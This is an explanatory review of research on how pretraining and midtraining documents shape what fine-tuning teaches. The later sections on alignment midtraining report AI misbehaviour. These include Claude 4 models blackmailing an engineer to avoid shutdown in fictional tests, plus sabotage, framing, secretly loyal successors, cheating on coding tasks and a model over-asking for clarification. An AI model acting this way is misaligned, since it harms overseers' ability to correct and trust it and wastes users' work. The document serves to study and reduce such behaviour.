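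Before fine-tuning, the researchers reset the output weights but kept the hidden ones. They proved that, among all the coefficients that fit the fine-tuning examples perfectly, the network ends at those with the lowest total cost. In the simplest case, giving a feature the new coefficient $z$ costs

$$\frac{s}{4}\left(1 - \sqrt{1 + \frac{4z^2}{s^2}} + \frac{2z}{s}\,\text{arcsinh}\,\frac{2z}{s}\right), \qquad s = 2\left(c + \sqrt{c^2 + \beta^2}\right)$$

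where $\beta$ is the feature's coefficient after pretraining and $c$ is the scale of the weights before pretraining.

For example, let $c$ be 0.01 and the new coefficient 1. The penalty is 0.23 for a feature that had a coefficient of 1 after pretraining, and 1.81 for one that pretraining never used. A rule that combines seven old features therefore has a lower penalty than a rule that uses a single new one, even if the engineer intended the new one. The penalty matters only while several rules fit the examples. With enough varied examples, only the correct coefficients fit, so the network has to use the new feature despite its higher penalty.

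Anguita and colleagues found a trade-off in this model between relying on pretraining and learning features during fine-tuning. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layer weaken this trade-off, which helps when the new task needs only some of the old features. The same settings affected fine-tuning in image networks and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, so how strongly pretraining constrains fine-tuning depends partly on engineering choices. An important limit of the theory is that its features exist from the start and only need weighting, whereas a real network has to build them.

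### New cities on an old map

To study how a network builds its features, researchers need a case where they know what a good representation looks like. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) used the positions of 5,075 real cities. The training text referred to each city only by a code number and never gave its coordinates. It contained seven kinds of statement, such as the distance between two cities or whether two lines between cities cross. A small transformer trained on all seven kinds nevertheless arranged the cities internally in something close to a world map. In the runs that Park tracked, this arrangement formed in roughly the first 15% of training and then hardly changed, although the loss kept falling.

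Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on statements about them, mixed with some of the original data. Fine-tuning on angles between the new cities and others made the model much better at every other kind of question about the new cities. After fine-tuning on distances, it could answer only distance questions about them. Training on distances together with another kind of statement often gave worse results than training on the other kind alone.

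Park used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to read coordinates from the model's activity, to find where the model had placed the new cities. When the fine-tuning data included distances, the model encoded these cities outside its map of the other cities, and the probe's errors on them were nearly ten times as large as when the data left distances out. When Park put the same 100 cities into the pretraining data instead, the probe located them as accurately as any others.

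All these statements were correct and consistent with one another, and the distances contained enough geographic information to place the cities. Park suggests that gradient descent can bypass a shared representation even when the model uses that representation to answer questions. Distance was the only task that clearly had this effect, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

### Similar losses, different abilities

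Yang and Park used a version of this world with 5,175 cities to study how much depends on the random seed. They pretrained 278 small transformers on the same kinds of statement, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each one on a new task, which was to find the signed angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test mixed cities from the two groups, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle.

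The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Always answering with the most common angle would have scored 10%. Yang and Park set a threshold of 20.5% for real generalisation, and 216 of the 278 models never reached it. The median model still got 89% of new angles right when all four cities came from one group, so an ordinary held-out test revealed little of this failure.

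Pretraining loss also predicted generalisation poorly. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss, only two were among the 15 that generalised best. The pretraining seed had more influence than the fine-tuning seed. In a random sample of 43 pretrained models, each fine-tuned ten times, the choice of pretrained model accounted for 74% of the variance. Yang and Park also combined the starting weights of one run with the data order of another. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders, or how well its data order did with other starting weights.

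D'Amour and colleagues had already found that differences between pretraining seeds persist after fine-tuning. Yang and Park changed the representations directly by feeding each city's true coordinates into the network throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed test rose from 17% to 90%. When they shuffled the coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, accuracy stayed at 17%. The gain therefore came from the correct geometry rather than from marking each city as a distinct object. The network failed when the researchers removed the coordinates at test time, so the 90% is best read as the most that fine-tuning can achieve when the correct coordinates are supplied.

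Next, they took a representation from a model that generalised well and copied it into one that generalised poorly. To do this, they continued pretraining the poor model on ordinary statements while penalising the squared difference between the two models' activity at the fifth of six layers. They kept this penalty during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained the poor model to match the good model's next-token probabilities. The last column shows a model whose pretraining data never related the two groups of cities.

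| Accuracy on the mixed test (%) | Poor model A | Poor model B | Groups kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Copying the good model's outputs | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Copying the good model's representation | 28.0 | 27.1 | 32.0 |

Poor models A and B already agreed with the good model on the most likely next token 81% of the time, and copying its outputs raised this only to 83% or 84%. Two models can thus give nearly the same answers in pretraining and still differ in what they can learn next.

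The poor models were still far below 90% after copying the representation, and their gain depended on maintaining the penalty. When Yang and Park copied the representation first and then fine-tuned normally, one model reached 20% and fell back to 13%, while the other reached only 10%. Normal fine-tuning seems to have undone much of the copying.

Yang and Park also found that the original models whose weights changed most during fine-tuning tended to generalise worst. They suspected that models with poor representations were fitting the examples by distorting those representations, so they repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on fast changes to each model's representation. Models with good representations still learned the task, but many others could no longer fit even the familiar examples. Accuracy on familiar examples now ranged from 10% to 86% and predicted accuracy on the mixed test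 better than before. So when a model's representation lacks a useful feature, fine-tuning can still succeed on its own examples, but what the model learns may not extend beyond them.

Yang and Park repeated the copying experiment on Pythia language models with 160 million and 410 million weights, using ten public pretraining runs for each size. The fine-tuning text stated which city each invented person lived in and which country each city was in. The test asked which country a person lived in, which the text stated for some people but never for those in the test. The weakest 160-million-weight model scored 22% after ordinary fine-tuning, 26% with a penalty that kept its representation close to the original, and 40% when it copied a deep layer of a better model. Copying raised the scores of two 410-million-weight models from 28% and 37% to around 50%.

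Copying early layers added little or nothing. A first round on the larger models failed, and the researchers then moved to deeper layers and weaker penalties. The result shows that the effect is not limited to maps of cities, but not how large it is in a frontier model. Companies usually pretrain such a model only once at full size, so nobody can compare runs from different seeds.

### When pretraining keeps two groups apart

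Except in the last column of the table, these comparisons keep the training data fixed and either vary the seed or alter the representation directly. They show that a representation can limit fine-tuning, but not that different training data would have produced a better representation.

In the condition relevant to data selection, pretraining never related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere, and the models formed two separate maps. None of 30 fine-tuning runs passed the threshold on the mixed test. That result is unsurprising by itself, because the data contained little information about how the two maps fit together.

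Yang and Park then supplied the missing information by training the separated models on all seven kinds of statement, with cities from both groups, before training them on the angle task. The two maps became less distinct but did not merge. Accuracy on the mixed test averaged 11%, and none of 25 runs passed the threshold. Mixing general data into the fine-tuning did not help either. Copying the representation from a model pretrained on mixed statements into a separated model raised its accuracy to 32%, so a network of this size can hold and use a joint map, even though supplying the relations after pretraining did not produce one.

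The 25 runs are weaker evidence than 25 independent runs would be, because they came from only five pretrained models, each fine-tuned with five seeds. Of the models pretrained on mixed statements from the start, 78% also stayed below the threshold, so five chosen at random would all stay below it about 28% of the time. The maps' failure to merge is some further evidence that the order of the data was the cause.

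The later training was also short, at most about a tenth as long as pretraining. In Kleinman and colleagues' experiment on filling in a grid of numbers, enough later data removed the effect of a bad start, and much longer training on mixed statements might do the same here. Real web text also seldom separates two subjects so completely. Still, an engineer who filters out text connecting two subjects and plans to add the connection in fine-tuning cannot assume that the later examples will have the same effect as the text that was removed.

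### Facts that a model can recall but not build on

Nobody knows the ideal map for a real language model, but researchers can measure how easily they can read a fact from the model's activity with a simple formula. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested whether this measure predicts what fine-tuning can teach. They used 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion weights each and 70 relations, such as the one between a place and its continent.

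For each relation, such as the continent a city is in, researchers replaced the answers with arbitrary labels, usually animals. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the model on statements about a fictional novel in which the emblem of Paris shows the crab. The statements didn't mention continents. They then asked the model about a place absent from the fine-tuning data, such as Munich. A model could answer "crab" only by using something it already encoded about Paris and Munich.

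Every model learned the labels in its fine-tuning examples perfectly, but accuracy on new places, people and companies varied widely between relations. Accuracy on these new subjects was higher for relations where a linear classifier could more accurately read the original answer from the pretrained model's activity. Within each model, the correlation across the 70 relations was between 0.87 and 0.92. Accuracy correlated less strongly with how well the model could recall the original answers, at 0.63 to 0.74. After Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the number of answers and examples, and how often the subjects appeared in a large text collection, the correlation with the classifier's accuracy was still 0.70 to 0.82. They call facts that support further learning "active" and facts that the model can only recall "inert".

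Some of this correlation was probably inevitable. The classifier and the fine-tuned model both learn from a sample of subjects and then answer for new ones, so both will do well on a relation that is easy to guess. But the results suggest that fine-tuning mostly didn't teach the model to recall "Europe" and then translate it into "crab", although it adjusted every weight and could in principle have done so. That method would have worked for any fact the model could recall.

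The models' mistakes partly support this interpretation. Mehri and Schütze translated each wrong animal back into the answer it stood for. The classifier's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the errors were shuffled. The pretrained model's own three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% when shuffled. Most errors had some other explanation, and Mehri and Schütze did not test whether making a fact easier to read improved fine-tuning.

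The choice of pretraining data may affect which facts become linear. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as France and Paris, appeared in the same training sequence. For each relation, they approximated the model's computation with a linear formula

$$o \approx W s + b$$

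where $s$ is the activity for the subject, $o$ is the activity from which the model produces its answer, and $W$ and $b$ are the same for every subject. To test the formula, they used it to edit a model's activity and checked whether the answer changed as intended, for example from "trumpet" to "guitar" for Miles Davis.

The success rate of these edits correlated at 0.82 with how often the pairs appeared together. Edits worked more than 90% of the time, on average, once a relation's pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J, and 4,000 times for the much smaller OLMo-1B. Whether the model reached that number early or late in pretraining did not seem to matter.

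Below these numbers, a model can recall a fact without encoding it linearly. OLMo-7B could name a star's constellation 84% of the time when the prompt contained a few examples, but edits based on the formula worked only 44% of the time. A star and its constellation had appeared together 21 times on average. If Mehri and Schütze are right, such facts would be a poor basis for fine-tuning. Filtering out most mentions of a subject could then leave a model that still answers questions about it correctly but generalises badly from new examples about it. The two studies measure linearity differently, and neither changed the pretraining data, so this chain of effects is plausible but untested.

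### Jumps between neighbouring checkpoints

What fine-tuning can teach may also depend on when pretraining stops. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, from the Olmo 3 and Apertus families. Their tests include a surface pattern that leads to the wrong answer. In one, the prompt contains 32 solved sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. To get it right, the model has to do the arithmetic instead of continuing the pattern.

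The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call such jumps *mode-hopping*. They also found them in other tests, including one of surprising but true statements and one of puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong.

They checked several ordinary explanations:

- **Noisy tests:** accuracy on ten common datasets stayed steady over the same checkpoints.
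- **An artefact of right-or-wrong scoring:** the jumps also appeared in the probabilities that the models gave to the answers.
- **Too little training:** the models had trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a standard formula recommends for their size.
- **A change in the data mixture:** all the checkpoints came from general pretraining on randomly shuffled text.
- **Jitter from individual batches:** one more training step hardly changed the answers, even with a large learning rate, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the jumps without removing them.

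The check on individual batches tests stability only over a single step. It does not rule out slower swings over the many steps between neighbouring checkpoints, which are 20 billion tokens apart in the arithmetic example.

Wen and colleagues propose that general methods compete for a model's limited capacity with shallow ones learned early in training. The text in each stretch of pretraining may then decide which method wins. Their proposal would explain why the larger models solved the tasks more often, while the Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights stayed near 0% on one letter-counting test throughout. But they measured the models' answers and did not observe the competing methods inside the model.

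The model also doesn't seem to switch on every task at once. Wen and colleagues swapped the "positive" and "negative" labels in two sets of film reviews to see whether models would follow the examples in the prompt or the labels' usual meanings. Accuracy on the two sets had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and accuracy on swapped sentiment labels had almost no correlation with accuracy on swapped topic labels. Measures of the complexity of a model's internal activity did not reliably identify the good checkpoints, so it would be hard to find them by looking for the simplest solution.

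In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models from different checkpoints on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function, then asked the models to describe it. Their success varied with the starting checkpoint. So did emergent misalignment, the broadly harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

Wen and colleagues then compared a checkpoint that had done well on their tests with one that had done badly. After identical fine-tuning on mathematics, the better one, taken at 4.5 trillion tokens, scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, while the other, taken at 4.9 trillion, scored 29.8%. After general post-training, the better one was also more robust to attacks that supply the opening of a harmful answer for the model to continue, scoring 53% compared with 21%. It also did better on both measures than the final checkpoints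 of pretraining and midtraining.

Other work also suggests that the last checkpoint is not always the best place to start. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that extending the pretraining of OLMo-1B to 3 trillion tokens made it over 2% worse after instruction tuning. They attribute this to pretraining for too long, which is a different problem from sudden jumps. Wen and colleagues chose their two main checkpoints for how much the checkpoints differed, so a typical pair would probably differ less.

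They also tested whether selecting pretraining data could make the behaviour stable. They took an intermediate checkpoint of the 32-billion-weight model and continued its pretraining on three sets of text. One was a random sample, one was text that had encouraged pattern-copying in the original run, and one was text that had encouraged real arithmetic, as measured by the test with the sums. The model kept switching between the two behaviours on the random text, but on each selected set it settled into the intended one.

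This experiment is small, but it changes the training data of a model far larger than the city transformers, and it supports the idea that pretraining text influences which method a model uses. Wen and colleagues call it preliminary. They selected the text with the same test they used to judge the result, and they tried it on only one task, so it is unclear whether the selected text would improve other kinds of reasoning.

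The result is also puzzling because the original text was in random order, so two stretches of many billions of tokens should contain almost the same mixture of topics and styles. If one stretch helps more with arithmetic and another with copying, the cause must be something finer than the broad proportions that engineers usually adjust. Wen and colleagues do not identify what the helpful text has in common, which an engineer would need to know to choose such text for a new model.

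## How earlier documents change what later examples teach

Fine-tuning examples often fit several rules, and what a model learned earlier affects which of them it adopts. So before giving a model examples of good answers, some developers now train it on documents about how an AI behaves and why, written as articles, memos or stories instead of conversations. They hope the model will then learn a better general rule from the same examples. Researchers call this *alignment midtraining* or *synthetic document fine-tuning*. "Alignment" here means that an AI system acts as its developers and users intend, and "misalignment" means that it does not.

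If a text gives instructions to an AI assistant, a pretrained model predicts what such an assistant would write. It can draw on all the AIs described in its training data, from research papers to science fiction. Each is a possible *persona*, a consistent character that the model can imitate. A polite and correct answer in the post-training data fits many of these personas, including an honest assistant and a scheming one that is behaving well for now. If most of the AIs in the earlier text were honest, the model is more likely to adopt the honest persona.

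The laws of probability give a rough picture of how this could work. Suppose that rules A and B are the only candidates. For an ideal Bayesian learner,

$$\text{final odds of A over B} = \text{odds after the documents} \times r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n$$

where $r_i$ is the probability that A gives to the answer in example $i$, divided by the probability that B gives to it. If both rules predict an answer equally well, $r_i$ is 1. So if the documents leave odds of 9 to 1 in favour of A, the odds will still be 9 to 1 after 8,000 ambiguous examples. But if one more example has an answer with a probability of 1% under A and 90% under B, the odds fall to 1 to 10. On this account, documents can decide what ambiguous examples teach, and a few clear counterexamples can undo their effect. Gradient descent is not an ideal Bayesian learner, so both predictions need testing.

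Li and colleagues (2026) tried a simple version of the first. They trained models on documents that connected a liking for cream cheese either with affordability or with pro-American values, then fine-tuned them on the same chats in favour of cream cheese. If the documents change what the chats teach, the two groups should end up with different values. But the documents could also promote those values by themselves, whatever the chats contain. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, separated the two effects by calculating

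$$[T(\text{both}) - T(\text{chats only})] - [T(\text{documents only}) - T(\text{neither})]$$

where $T$ measures how strongly a model expresses the value. The result is zero if the documents have the same effect with and without the chats.

Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models with both values. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The model with the strongest effect for affordability had almost none for America, and the reverse was true of another. The researchers had to reconstruct some of the original materials and used one training run per condition. Still, the combination of documents and examples seems to have a real effect that varies a great deal between models.

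### Adding documents and removing them

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, varied what models read about AIs during pretraining. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One version received this text unchanged. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove text about AI and about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, then replaced the removed 9.3% of the pretraining text with repeats of the rest. The other two received the unfiltered text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions, acting well in one version's documents and badly in the other's.

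The test had 4,174 questions with two possible actions each. In one, the model must design its successor, either as an AI that shares its developers' goals or as one that is secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The bad option always offered something useful for many purposes, such as resources or protection from being shut down. For 2,671 of the questions, the team had generated thousands of documents about similar situations. It held back the other 1,503, which came from a textbook, to see whether the effect would extend to them.

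| Share of misaligned choices (%) | Questions with related documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 45 | 40 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9 | 6 |

Adding examples of AI behaving well reduced misaligned choices far more than removing text about AI. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model learned little about what could go wrong in high-stakes situations because its training data contained almost no text about AIs in them. Many of the added documents described an AI that considered the harmful option, rejected it and gave its reasons. Combining the two methods gave about the same result as adding the documents alone, so a developer who adds them may not need the filter.

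The comparison is somewhat unfair to filtering because the team wrote the documents around situations from the test, while the filter removed neutral and favourable descriptions of AI along with unfavourable ones. A filter aimed only at stories of misbehaviour might have done better. The held-out questions partly address this problem, but the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote both sets of questions in the same format and about the same kinds of risk. Oddly, the documents about badly behaved AIs had no effect on answers to the held-out questions, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains so many such stories that more make little difference.

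The version with the good documents did modestly worse on general ability. After post-training, it averaged 45% on seven standard tests, compared with 49% for the unfiltered version. Each full run took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, so the team trained only one model per condition and could not measure how much of this gap was due to chance.

### What remains after post-training

Tice and colleagues gave all four versions the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the models were then tested with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version with the good documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time and the unfiltered version 34%. So the documents still had an effect after post-training. But the safety examples in post-training were mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests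 from users, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. Post-training that targeted the same problems as the documents might have closed more of the gap.

The version trained on text about badly behaved AIs also ended up less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues mention a possible explanation from work on toxic text: bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that represents it clearly. If so, a document can have opposite effects on a pretrained model and on the finished one.

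In a post about the same project, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, the team reported that later fine-tuning on harmless material partly undid the effect of post-training. The models moved back towards the rates of misalignment they had shown after midtraining. When a developer releases a model for others to fine-tune, behaviour that comes only from post-training may therefore be the first to be lost.

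The documents also had an effect when the team added them only in a final stage before post-training. This extra stage had one billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half from repeated midtraining text. After post-training, the resulting model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout, even though it had seen only about a tenth as many of them. Before post-training, adding the documents late also had the larger effect.

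Tice and colleagues say they have no clear explanation. A plausible one is that documents spread through pretraining are followed by hundreds of billions of tokens of other text, which weakens what the model learned from them, while documents at the end are followed only by post-training. The documents at the end also made up half of the last stage, instead of 1%. The result gives no sign of a critical period for learning how AIs behave. It is also convenient for developers, who can try several sets of documents on one pretrained model.

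It also complicates the claim that pretraining is special. In a comment on *Alignment Pretraining*, one reader guessed that the content of the documents mattered more than when they appeared in training, and that much of the effect came from their similarity to the test questions. The reader proposed fine-tuning an ordinary pretrained model on the same documents, in the same quantity, and then applying the usual post-training. The late-insertion runs come close to this, and their results mostly support the reader's guess about timing.

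OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, supported the guess about closeness. OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. It trained the first on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens), the second on the same number of their documents about badly behaved AIs, and the third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, using mathematics, coding and related questions. OpenAI left out safety training so that it would not mask the effect of the documents.

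On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three versions scored in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller than in the original study. They were smaller still on the textbook questions. OpenAI then ran seven chat tests on other subjects, including deception in situations taken from real ChatGPT conversations. On five of them, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the model trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same. The documents about good AIs gave better results on a blackmail scenario, and those about bad AIs did so on a test of concern for human well-being. On tasks where the model acts as an agent, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

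Both versions with documents did at least as well as the version without them on every chat test. OpenAI suspects that reading about misalignment of either kind makes the subject more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour more quickly in later training. But the documents might also have made the models better at recognising a test, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. It seems fairly safe to conclude that these particular stories mainly changed answers to questions that resembled them.

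### Examples that include the reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, reports more success. It addresses a failure in which Claude 4 models, in fictional tests, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of their safety training had been ordinary chats, while in these tests the model read emails and used tools by itself. Kutasov and colleagues think the model lacked relevant safety training and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in dramatic stories. In one scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Its safety training may have linked good behaviour partly to the character called Claude.

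The team tried to fix this by training on similar scenarios. They generated tens of thousands of situations in which an AI could reach its goal unethically, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI declined to do so. Training on these reduced the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%.

The team then generated the answers again with an added instruction to think carefully about honesty, rules and human oversight, and deleted the instruction before training. The AI in these transcripts also declined, but it was more likely to explain its values. Misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The difference persisted when they cut all the datasets to 8,000 transcripts, so it did not come from having more examples.

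A refusal without reasons fits two lessons equally well: a general concern for honesty, or a narrow rule such as declining whenever a scene contains an obvious temptation. An explanation makes the model more likely to learn the general lesson. The explanations here were part of the visible answer because the team had turned off the model's private reasoning. They may also have improved the examples in ways unrelated to this ambiguity, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

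In the most efficient examples, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical problem, and the AI gave advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios with good reasoning, which had cut misbehaviour to about 1%. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader alignment assessment.

The results depended heavily on how the team wrote the advice. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

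Training a model on scenarios like those in a test can also keep the test from revealing a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, unlike Claude Opus 4.5, had trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

Training examples that are each sensible can teach a bad rule if they are too uniform. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes an attempt to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. The team included only unclear requests in the training data, so the model had no examples of when not to ask. It started asking for clarification all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?"

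Anthropic also used documents in the narrower sense. Training on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that act well reduced misbehaviour, although the stories were not about blackmail. A larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour on models that had and had not been trained on the documents. The models trained on them kept their advantage throughout.

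These results come from a developer testing its own methods on its own models, with data that outsiders don't have. They are valuable because the models were close to the frontier, but they don't isolate the cause as well as a test in which researchers know exactly which rules fit the examples.

### Identical examples, opposite choices

Baines and colleagues built such a test around an invented trading world, where an AI dispatcher assigns sailing crews to voyages. The dispatcher could either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter that never mentions cost. The charter excludes crews that are unqualified or have already completed three runs that week. Among the rest, it gives priority to the crew with the fewest runs that year, with further rules for breaking ties.

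The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of midtraining text. One version was trained on text about dispatchers who follow the charter, another on text about dispatchers who maximise profit, and a control version on unrelated text. All three then had general instruction training, followed by training on the same 8,192 dispatching examples, in which the charter and the price always favoured the same crew.

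One example describes a five-day voyage for three sailors, with a difficulty rating of 4. Only one of the five crews, Kest, has a skill rating of at least 4, so the charter requires Kest. Kest is also the cheapest. It charges a fixed fee of 40 coins, 20 per sailor per day and a supplement of 65, for a total of 40 + 20 × 3 × 5 + 65 = 405, while the next cheapest crew would cost 510. The model's answer assigns Kest in a single line without giving a reason, so either rule explains it.

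The team then tested the models on voyages for which the rules favoured different crews. The model trained on documents about the charter chose the charter's crew 90% of the time, and the model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Both models had been trained on the same dispatching examples, so the earlier documents determined which rule they followed. The control model chose the charter's crew 37% of the time and the cheapest crew 55% of the time.

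Next, the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases in which the two rules disagreed and the answer followed one of them. Each cell shows the percentage of answers that named the charter's crew, then the percentage that named the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Earlier documents | All examples ambiguous | 164 favour the cheapest crew | 164 favour the charter's crew |
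|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Unrelated | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| About profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

After training on 164 examples in favour of the cheapest crew, the model midtrained on documents about the charter followed it 13% of the time, down from 90% and only slightly above the control model's 5%. A version midtrained on a billion tokens about the charter, more than five times as many, still followed it only 17% of the time. The documents about profit had a more lasting effect. The model midtrained on those documents still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the charter's crew after 164 examples in favour of the charter.

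The charter and "choose the cheapest" agree on 98% of the examples, so only the other 2% contained information about which rule was right. "Choose the cheapest" fits all 8,192 examples, while the charter fits only 8,028, so a model that is supposed to learn from examples arguably should switch. In CoinRun, a similarly small share of counterexamples helped to correct an unintended goal, but here it replaced an intended one. Developers therefore need to make sure that the few examples that distinguish the rules are correct, which is hard when nobody has noticed that those examples distinguish them.

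The change appeared in the models' crew assignments but not in conversation. Baines and colleagues compared the charter model trained only on ambiguous examples with the one whose examples included the 164 exceptions. Both knew the charter's clauses equally well, recited them when asked how they would choose a crew, and said about equally often that they would put a rule before profit. But the model trained with the exceptions assigned crews differently. It also became more sensitive to price, and followed the charter less as the charter's crew became more expensive. It apparently still had some preference for the charter but weighed it against cost.

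Documents did provide some protection in another of their experiments, which repeated Li and colleagues' work on the kind of tests Anthropic used. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5, an open model with 32 billion weights, on examples of good behaviour. When 2% of the examples showed the opposite behaviour, misbehaviour rose from 6% to 31% in the version that was first trained on documents about the intended values, compared with 65% in the version without documents. When the share was 20%, the version with documents reached 67%, as high as the original model's rate before any of this training.

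### Rules that the examples leave out

Developers cannot demonstrate every behaviour they want, so much of the appeal of documents is that they could teach rules that no later example covers. Baines and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on examples that all followed the charter, but in which only five of its seven clauses ever decided the answer. The midtraining documents covered all seven clauses.

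Both the charter model and the control model learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, so the documents added little on those clauses. On voyages that depended on the other two clauses, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of correct choices from 19% to 53%. In Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. These are real gains, but even GLM-4.5-Air still chose wrongly on almost half of these voyages, which is too often for a reliable dispatcher.

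Some of the gain probably came from examples inside the documents. About half of the documents worked through particular cases, much as the fine-tuning examples did. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing clauses with general descriptions, the gain shrank. In a smaller Gemma model trained on ambiguous examples, documents with worked cases raised charter-following from 22% to 65%, while descriptions alone raised it to 37%. This is discouraging for behaviour that developers cannot demonstrate anywhere, because describing a rule had much less effect than showing it in use.

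In another invented setting, later examples even suppressed what documents had taught. The researchers wrote documents about "Python 4", a fictional programming language in which, for example, every line ends with two semicolons. They fine-tuned models on programs that used four of its new rules but never needed four others. Before this fine-tuning, the largest model followed those other four rules in 75% of the tests designed for them. This fell to 68% after 256 examples and 50% after 1,024. The two smaller models ended at 24% and 9%.

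None of the examples broke the missing rules. Perhaps the models learned that Python 4 was ordinary Python with four changes, because the programs showed only those four. If so, leaving a behaviour out of the examples can teach models not to use it, even when earlier documents describe it clearly.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the charter documents further. The team replaced the fixed dispatching examples with rewards, given to a Gemma 4 model for correct answers to voyages on which both rules agreed. When they answered without reasoning first, versions trained with and without the charter documents both came to prefer the cheapest crew. Only about eight percentage points separated them, a much smaller gap than supervised examples had left.

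When the model could reason first, the documents had given it a moderate advantage in following the charter, and this advantage shrank slightly during reinforcement learning. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted phrases that appeared only in the charter documents but still chose the cheapest crew, so it had kept information from the documents that no longer determined its choice. The researchers are not sure whether it forgot some of the rules or disregarded them.

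Most of these conditions had a single training run, and dispatching crews is far simpler than acting well in the world. Baines and colleagues also acknowledge that frontier developers may have better methods. But the invented settings have an advantage over tests of real values, because the researchers knew which rules each example supported.

### Which later training erodes earlier values

Post-training can weaken a value even when none of the training examples oppose it. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) studied this in *Helpfulness Hurts*. They started with a version of Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion weights, that had trained on 3,000 synthetic texts about compassion for animals. They fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness from the Dolly dataset and another on 5,000 coding examples. A separate model then graded the answers to 30 English questions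 in which animals' interests were at stake.

| Later training | Compassion score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2 |
| Helpfulness examples | 35.7 |
| Coding examples | 65.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness | 15.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on coding | 30.3 |

Fine-tuning on code raised the score by five points, which could be due to chance. Fine-tuning on helpfulness lowered it by almost 25 points. In one example, a farmer asks about managing wild horses. The model trained on Dolly gave advice on culling and fencing, while the model trained on code also discussed humane alternatives. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness examples and compassionate answers rely on overlapping parts of the model's representation, so changing one disturbs the other, but they did not measure this overlap.

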